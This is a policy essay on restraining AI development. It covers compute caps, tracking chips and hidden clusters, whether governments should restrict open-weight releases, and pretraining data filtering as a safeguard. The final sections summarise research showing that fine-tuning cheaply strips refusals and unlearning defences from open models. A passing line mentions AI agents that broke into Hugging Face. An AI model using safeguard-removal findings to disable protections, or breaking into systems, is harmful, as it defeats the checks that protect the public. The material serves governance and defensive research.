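Two countries that agreed to restrain AI would want to check each other's chips in the same way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for those above 10^22, and move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take four years to reach the banned level. The limits are very strict, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the compute the treaty would allow. The draft comes from MIRI, which thinks superhuman AI could cause human extinction.

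*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with seven other proposals. Any such agreement has to prevent the misuse of monitored chips, keep track of new chips, and find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller clusters are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

| Cluster | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large |
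|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a shipping container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

One program for detecting data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This is a single public study with a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s if it tried hard enough.

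Sales records help narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, still enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

New chips are easier to track. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory. This works just as well when small clusters are a concern, although the theft of a few chips in transit is then a bigger problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to tracking data centres, because most data centres do no AI work and some run secret government networks.

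Some of the technology for monitoring chips is nearly ready. A chip can show roughly where it is by replying to a signal from trusted servers, since the reply can't travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that the servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Software can already recognise AI training from a cluster's power and network use with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator cooperates. A tamper-resistant counter on the chip, which would measure training compute directly, needs 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread.

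### How the window closes

*The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided later that they had to. Its argument runs as follows:

1. To prevent a dangerous training run, governments ban runs above a set amount of compute and monitor every cluster large enough to break the ban.
2. Better algorithms let developers train the same model with less compute, so the limit has to fall.
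3. A smaller cluster is then enough for a forbidden run, so governments have to monitor smaller clusters.
4. Developers also learn to train one model across many distant clusters, each too small to attract attention.
5. Eventually the necessary hardware is so common that no government can monitor it all.

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed for 100 days, which is about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that the compute needed falls by a constant factor, g, each year, that the run always lasts 100 days, and that better algorithms help clusters of every size equally. The number of chips needed then falls by the same factor each year.

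| Smallest cluster that is enough | Time until then if g is 3 | Time until then if g is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, where satellite detection starts to fail | 2.1 years | 10 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 4.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 H100s | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 16 H100s, the limit in the draft treaty | 8.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 H100 | 10.5 years | 4.2 years |

At the slower rate, counters on chips could become widespread when the necessary cluster has shrunk to between 15 and 240 chips. At the faster rate, the counters would come too late.

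The table assumes H100s, but newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year. With g at 3, the power needed for the forbidden run would fall 4.8-fold a year, and the cluster's power would drop from 100 MW to 10 MW in about 18 months instead of 25. A government could also use fewer chips for longer. Ten thousand H100s could finish the original run in less than three years without any new algorithms.

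Splitting training between sites makes detection harder still. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, the same as 5,500 American homes. They think a determined government would accept a 30% increase in cost. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, but it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier models. Inspectors could respond by limiting how much data flows in and out of a cluster, since answering users' questions requires far less data transfer than training does.

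Control of chips and data centres can also stop working suddenly. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, a few chips can run it, and *The Closing Window* argues that no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. The top open models take up about a terabyte. If someone publishes the weights, inspectors would have to watch every machine able to run them, a much bigger job than watching training. Nobody knows in advance which model will first create this problem, so the paper recommends acting early.

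### An informal exchange about Anthropic's figures

The starting point of 100,000 chips may already be too high. After Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, three users of the LessWrong forum discussed the consequences for treaty proposals. Their comments were informal, posted within hours, and are not research.

backslashN called the figures "really bad news" for most proposals that depend on verifying compute. One of these, known as Plan A, would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN feared that unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous, or already were, but hoped this was a misunderstanding. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's authors had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

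Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He guessed that even with 2026 methods, a model as good as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would take 10^26 FLOP. On the assumptions above, that is a 100-day run on about 23,000 H100s, still large enough for satellites to find. But the cluster needed would shrink to 10,000 chips in about nine months if g is 3, and in less than four months if g is 16. Nesov also guessed that Anthropic's next large model would take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 350,000 H100s for 100 days. If so, inspectors could still detect training runs for the next frontier model while losing the ability to detect runs that match the current one.

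### Would limits on compute slow the discovery of better algorithms?

Researchers need compute for their experiments, so a cap on compute might slow the progress that makes monitoring harder. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this idea on 36 improvements to pre-training that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the discoveries would have fit under various caps.

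About half of the 36 techniques could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Limiting hardware to the speed of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. Nine of the 36 took almost no operations to develop, in many cases because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and didn't need a full training run to prove they worked. The experiments behind the original Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at half its peak speed could do in less than a day.

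Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but losing half the discoveries would still matter. If all 36 were equally valuable and nobody found substitutes, losing half would reduce annual efficiency gains from a factor of 3 to about 1.7 (the square root of 3), and a tenfold fall in required compute would take 4.2 years instead of 2.1. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, or larger, because published papers leave out failed experiments and later tests at full scale. The study covers only pre-training and only methods that appeared in open models.

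The compute used to discover better algorithms has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical discovery in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, so a cap at those levels might slow progress more than the past record suggests. For now, Barnett thinks countries under US export controls already have enough chips to keep discovering better algorithms. This is why Scher and colleagues want their treaty to restrict some AI research directly, although they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

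### What still takes a lot of compute

The arithmetic above probably overstates how dangerous small clusters will be. Some of the largest algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs, so what the last rows of the table describe could take much longer to happen. A small laboratory could have discovered the Transformer, for example, but only a large one could get its full benefit.

The newest abilities also tend to appear first where there is the most compute. Scher and Thiergart accept that if a government cares only about the most capable models at any given time, it may be enough to watch whoever has the most chips. That would warn of a new danger but wouldn't stop smaller groups from reproducing the same ability later.

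Chips remain scarce, especially in China. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite four years of export controls, but many of them were renting American chips abroad, so we can infer little from their record about what a tighter rule would do. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites a CNBC report that reduced access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could together widen the gap between Chinese and American models through 2027. Chinese analysts in the article say tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing power, while demand for affordable AI services in China could speed up the move to domestic chips. Ansari describes a game-theory study in which very strict controls push a rival to build its own industry and very loose ones let it evade them.

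Someone who already has a dangerous model still needs compute to use it widely. At the prices in UK AISI's hacking tests, ten thousand full-length attacks on its simulated network would cost about $460,000 with GLM-5.2 and $12,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running thousands of copies of a frontier model to do AI research would require a cluster that is hard to hide. But a fraudster can manage with one old chip, and a person who wants advice on a weapon needs only one copy of the model.

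This limit weakens as models become cheaper to run, and governments have no good plan for using it. Ansari finds that most proposed hardware controls target training and that nobody has worked out a comprehensive way to govern inference compute.

### What it costs to watch smaller machines

The burden already falls more heavily on local companies than on American ones. The November rule requires a US licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion to China. American companies that operate data centres in these countries are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, but local companies that want to build their own clusters are not.

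Under the draft treaty, a university with 1,000 H100s would have to put them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, the treaty's limit, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would also cover many start-ups and hospitals. The limits on training would not affect small projects. Adapting an 8-billion-parameter model to Amharic, which takes about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, would need no approval, but training such a model from scratch, as Meta did, would require it. To keep the same level of protection if g is 3, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit to five after one year and to one or two after two years.

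*The Closing Window* suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. Scher and Thiergart would add tax incentives or cheap shared facilities for universities and start-ups that move their chips into large data centres. That would be a fair exchange for many users, but it would not suit a hospital that can't send its records elsewhere, or a government that wants its own machines because it fears losing access to someone else's.

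If ordinary gaming computers became powerful enough for work on dangerous models, inspectors would have to monitor people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it would be morally undesirable. They accept that a government could abuse the powers in their proposed treaty, which include tracking researchers, but argue that a superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would be a greater threat to freedom. Only readers who think superintelligence is close will find this persuasive. Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards against abuse.

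The strongest proposed controls would let an authority switch chips off remotely. Smaller countries would have little say in how anyone used that power, and Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving so much leverage to the few that produce them. Some designs would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked one out in detail.

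## Should governments restrict the release of model weights?

No major government forbids developers to publish model weights, though officials in the United States and China have considered restrictions. The strongest argument for restricting releases is that a release cannot be undone, so a government that waits for clear proof of harm will act too late. The strongest argument against restrictions is that most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If the United States stopped its own companies from releasing weights, criminals would still have the Chinese models, and everyone else would have fewer models to choose from.

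### Why a release can't wait for proof

Seger and colleagues made an early case for restraint in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openness had served software well but argued that some future models might be so capable that the risks of publishing them would outweigh the benefits. Developers can't withdraw published weights, keep users from removing the safeguards, or see what anyone does with a private copy.

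A government that wrongly delays a harmless model can allow it later, but one that wrongly allows a dangerous model can't take it back. Suppose that each month of delay costs the public B in lost benefits, and that there is a probability p that m months of testing would uncover a danger and prevent harm worth H. The delay is worthwhile if

p × H > m × B

With invented figures of $100 million a month, six months and a probability of 1%, the harm would have to exceed $60 billion. A model that helps fraudsters would probably not cause that much damage, but one that helped someone start a pandemic could cause far more. The harm includes only what the release would add, so it is close to zero if people can already download an equally dangerous model.

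Developers currently decide mostly for themselves whether to release model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly, and proposes that the degree of openness depend on a rigorous risk assessment. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, warns that without such standards each release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

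Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and critics accused it of wanting a ban on such models to protect its business. In July 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never asked for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, and so would have to include China.

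Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thinks Anthropic opposes a ban in name only. This criticism has some merit for the most capable models. Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model could both help someone make a pathogen. The closed model's developer can add filters, monitor users and argue that the service is safe. The open-weight model's developer has to assume that users will remove the safeguards, so the model can pass a safety test only if it lacks the ability altogether. The same test could therefore allow the closed model and block the open-weight one.

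However, that difference reflects a difference in risk, and Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle.

### Openness as a check on power

More than 200 companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia organised in July. They argue that open weights let customers change suppliers, keep control of their data and avoid paying frontier prices for simple tasks. They also argue that if a few closed models run everything, a flaw or break-in at one company can affect a large part of the economy, and outsiders may not be able to see what went wrong. The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights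 and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose "premature restrictions" and want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power.

The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and many of the others host open-weight models or build products on them. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after their absence had become news.

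In *Open-Access AI* (2024), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma doubt that open weights can do as much for democracy, innovation and accountability as their supporters claim. Users still need the hardware to run a large model, and they depend on a few companies to release the next one.

The two sides disagree most sharply about defence. The signatories say defenders need models as good as the attackers', and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July break-in supports this. Amodei replies that broad access could just as easily help attackers more than defenders. He worries most about biology, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years.

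For hacking, events in 2026 have tested both predictions. In the autumn Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had leaked in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and that little had visibly changed in the month after its release. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his claim but admits he is nervous about it. He now expects an expensive change in how companies maintain software and is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

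Lambert cites a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page, and finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. But a month without reported attacks is weak evidence that open release is safe, since victims may take longer to notice a break-in. The large number of newly discovered flaws is also weak evidence of danger, because it doesn't show how many of them attackers have exploited or which models they used.

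Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* draws a similar distinction between cybercrime and bioterrorism. It predicts that if criminals did billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, people would panic and governments would ban new releases long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism is scarier, though most bioterrorists have been bad at it. A ban on new releases would not stop people from using the model that had already caused the damage. A country might tolerate that model's continued use after a series of hacks, but not after an engineered pandemic.

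### Is closed frontier development more urgent?

Some people who are very worried about AI think the argument over open weights is a distraction. In the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the main danger is AI systems improving themselves until nobody can control them. According to the post, current open-weight models aren't intelligent enough to start this process and can't work for long enough. Smaller laboratories couldn't use these models to start it either, because AI research takes an enormous amount of compute. Frontier companies have both the chips and much stronger internal models.

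danielms therefore wants governments to stop frontier development, and says this doesn't require a ban on open weights. The post discusses a bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, so the conclusion suits the employer, but a pause would also leave that company waiting longer for better models.

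The main objection to releasing model weights is that open-weight models follow the frontier closely. The essay *We Have No Plan for Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that even if companies such as Anthropic develop good methods for keeping their own models under control, this won't solve the problem worldwide. Many of those methods don't work once anyone can modify the model. If the lag is six months, a dangerous capability in a company's closed model in January could be in a model anyone can download by July.

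The two arguments are compatible. Halting frontier development would also slow open-weight developers, who learn from the leading companies' outputs and published methods. Without a halt, a ban on open weights would not restrict the models inside the largest companies, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, objects to open weights for nearly the opposite reason. He calls them "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this. If Ball is right, someone who shares danielms's fears has a reason to welcome open weights.

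### What governments have decided

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more enthusiastic about open models. It let developers decide whether to release their weights, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models.

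In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of advanced models before release. A senior official said further action on open models was possible, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). But *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the August plan for the reviews left open models out. About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that officials were preparing to include powerful open models.

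Whether to restrict Chinese models is a separate dispute. CEPA's *AI Confusion* describes two camps in Washington. One wants to restrict American companies' use of Chinese models, arguing that their developers stole American technology and that the models threaten national security. The other thinks such restrictions would mainly benefit expensive closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists several measures the administration has considered, including an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

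By mid-October the government had done none of this, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Congress was considering narrower limits. The proposed China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models from ten Chinese companies and models substantially derived from them. Companies that sell to the government might then avoid Chinese models in all their products. The software industry evidently still sees a risk of wider restrictions. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille,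 2026).

The EU's AI Act allows open release and places lighter duties on the providers of most open models. A provider that publishes its weights under a free and open licence can skip some of the technical documentation, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so the provider of a very capable open-weight model has the same duties as the provider of a closed one. The Act also lets the European Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, though this can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

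China's leaders have endorsed both openness and control. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". His next point was about security and "controllability", as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Chinese policy has used the same phrase about openness since 2017, before large language models existed, though some listeners took Xi's use of it as a decision in favour of open weights.

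Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials considered the risks of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already monitors the platforms that any large protest movement would need. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to do so. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), similarly thinks China may decide that the most capable models are too dangerous to release. The export controls that China proposed in October could give it a legal way to restrict such releases.

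### Releasing more American models instead

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that an American ban on open-weight models would make the world less safe because other countries would rely even more on Chinese models. Closed American models don't meet the needs of customers who want a cheap model they can modify and run themselves. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models and share its safety methods with China, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. An agreement on open models might also be easier to reach if both countries made them, since each would be giving something up.

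Hedlin makes three proposals. The government would promise a total of tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models met set standards of performance and safety. Federal agencies that need customised or self-hosted models would favour secure American open-weight ones. Closed developers would sell American open-weight companies the right to distil their models.

Such a programme could win over hospitals and businesses that now use Chinese models, but it would do little to stop criminals. Even with a safer American model available, they could keep using the Chinese models already on their computers if those helped them more. The case for the programme therefore rests mainly on competition and diplomacy.

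The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes encouraging open-weight releases with a legal privilege instead of a subsidy. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Any laboratory that used this "safe harbour" would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Several companies could then host each model and compete on price. According to the brief, developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are occasional and impossible to plan around.

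The idea has the advantage of making tests a condition of release. But the laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation, which publishing the weights would make easier. A laboratory might therefore decide that the safe harbour wasn't worth publishing its weights for. The public would then lose some useful cooperation on security and get no open model.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues against a ban on Chinese models on broader economic grounds. It compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised prices for drivers, and warns that other countries might retaliate. The comparison is less useful for judging security because model weights, unlike cars, can be copied and given to criminals for free.

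### Are model weights speech?

American courts are especially hostile to laws that make people get permission before they publish. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both the source code and a paper about it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional, according to an essay in Lawfare. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court could settle the question.

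The essay argues that there is no general right to publish model weights, because nobody can read billions of weights as a message, whereas people write source code and can read it. Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a good claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. If courts agreed, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and limited no more speech than necessary.

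Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between these two. It argues that when ChatGPT names its favourite Beatle, the answer isn't really a message from any person, since everyone at OpenAI may disagree with it. But it accepts that some AI laws could still violate free speech. A 2001 ruling by a federal appeals court in New York suggests how courts might compromise. The court treated a program for decrypting DVDs as speech, but still upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

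*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech, since nobody knows how the courts will rule. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in 1965, requiring censors to decide quickly and justify any refusal in court. A licensing body for model weights would probably need clear criteria, a deadline for its tests and a fast appeals process. A deadline of a few weeks might be too short for a difficult biological evaluation.

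Supporters of a ban on Chinese models might also cite the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, largely because the app could send Americans' data to China. That reasoning doesn't fit downloaded weights very well, since a hospital that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own server doesn't have to send the company any data.

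### Where export law stops

US export rules generally don't cover published software or technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration added controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This second exemption made sense because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. Each stronger open release, from any country, would therefore have freed more closed models from control. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule in May 2025, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

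The US government could narrow the export-control exemption for published material. It did so in 2020 for files that let a 3D printer make a gun, so those files remain under export control even when posted online. A similar exception for dangerous model weights would let the government require American companies to get a licence before publishing them. The change would probably face a free-speech challenge, and it would not affect copies already in circulation.

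Foreign models are harder for the United States to control. The January 2025 rule covered some closed weights produced abroad with advanced chips made using American technology, and the government could claim the same authority over open weights in a future rule. But if Moonshot published a model without a licence, the United States could only punish the company afterwards. It could put Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to a company. The listing might deter American businesses from using the model, but it wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

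Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls work only at the right chokepoints. Anthropic could comply with the June 2026 order on hosted Claude models by switching them off, but a developer can't switch off open weights that others have already downloaded. For an open-weight model, the practical chokepoints are the chips used to train it, the developer's decision to publish and the large companies that host it.

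### What a ban would require

A ban must first define which models it covers. A definition based on training compute misses small and efficient models, while testing for dangerous capabilities takes time and may miss some of them. Officials would then have to decide which people and companies to control.

| Restriction | What it could stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| No new releases by American companies | New American open-weight models | Foreign models and every existing copy |
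| No use of Chinese models by American businesses | Most legitimate commercial use in the United States | Use by criminals and by everyone abroad |
| No hosting or distribution of listed models in the United States | Easy downloads and rented access from American companies | Foreign sites, file sharing and private copies |
| A joint US-Chinese limit on releases above a set capability | Most new releases of dangerous models, if both countries enforced it | Existing copies, leaks and models from other countries |

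The first restriction would be easy to enforce, because few American companies train strong open-weight models, but it would have little effect on misuse. Amazon's Ergo, for example, is nearly three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so criminals could still use a better model if Ergo were removed.

The problem with the second restriction, as Amodei points out, is that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The restriction might still make sense as a way to keep hidden flaws out of government systems, but that is a much narrower aim, and the purchasing rules before Congress fit it better than a general ban would.

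Rules on Chinese models can be hard to apply to models derived from them. The Senate's defence bill covers models made from Chinese ones by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. An inspector can often recognise a fine-tuned copy because most of its weights barely differ from the original's. But a distilled model may share no weights with the model it learned from, so the inspector would need the developer's training records. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a substantial derivation. On a strict reading, the American model Inkling might count as a Chinese derivative because its developer, Thinking Machines, used text from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

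Controls on hosting would reach more people, because most users of large models rent access or download them from a few well-known sites. They wouldn't stop a determined group from copying the weights privately. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 is a file of about 1.4 terabytes, which takes just over three hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A 30-billion-parameter model takes two minutes and fits on a cheap memory stick. To stop private copying, a government would have to inspect people's internet traffic and computers, which no evidence of harm so far would justify.

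A joint limit is the only option in the table that would greatly reduce the supply of new dangerous models. It wouldn't need to cover ordinary open-weight models, so hospitals and small governments could keep most of the benefits described earlier. But it would require the United States and China to agree on a test, accept each other's results and bring in other countries with capable developers. It would also have to take effect before any developer released the weights of a model over the limit, because after that they would be available to everyone.

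## Can a model be released openly without its dangerous capabilities?

A developer can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. This holds up better after release than teaching the model to refuse, but someone with the right text can often put the knowledge back for less than $100. Filtering works better for biology, where much of the danger lies in specialised facts, than for hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming. When Moonshot cut hacking material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's score on a hacking test fell only from 90.5% to 81%.

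### Why refusals don't last

During post-training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it for declining. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes such training as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A little fine-tuning can undo the training, because the model has almost nothing new to learn.

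In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of modification. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, and counted only modifications that lowered its score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one modification, including five that researchers had given special defences. The scores measure compliance, not whether the advice would work. A company can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

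Some researchers have tried to remove the knowledge itself. "Unlearning" methods train a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles the signals that the subject normally produces inside the model. The survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that inventors of these methods often report that their defences withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other researchers test them, even the best last only several hundred steps (updates of the weights). Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

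### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to stop the model from learning the material in the first place. Their filter for biology works in three stages:

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on sensitive biology and lists their key terms.
2. A simple program searches all the training data for those terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents pass at this stage.
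3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and discards those it rates as too risky.

The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training the model. The whole job took a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the third stage and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining data.

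O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and tested them on biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they answered fewer correctly than the unfiltered model but more than models with circuit breaking. The filtered models showed no clear decline in abilities outside biology.

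The filter's main advantage was its resistance to fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the other defences withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not weaken the filter's protection.

That is a large improvement on a very low starting point. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.06% of the models' original training data, and one H100 running at half its peak speed could process them in about seven hours. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. It adds that an attacker would need a suitable collection of text, which may be hard to get, and enough skill to fine-tune a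 language model. Any real protection therefore comes from the need for data and skill, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be.

Filtering also did not stop a model from using harmful information that someone gave it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the model the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, and so did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

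This matters because many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is that easy to find, the user could have searched for it without the model. But human experts search technical subjects better than novices do, and models that know a subject may also search it better. If so, a filtered model would still help an attacker with research less than an unfiltered one would. Casper and colleagues know of no test of this on large models.

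### Does filtering work elsewhere?

Several studies in 2026 tested filtering on other subjects, and all found that it weakens the targeted ability while doing little harm to most others. Their results differ more on how hard it is to restore the weakened ability.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They hid individual medical tokens rather than discarding a whole document because of one paragraph. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute only about 30-fold.

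Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing a leading unlearning method, but undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues had found a more than tenfold advantage for a document filter. The two teams used different subjects, model sizes and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the tenfold advantage won't hold in every case.

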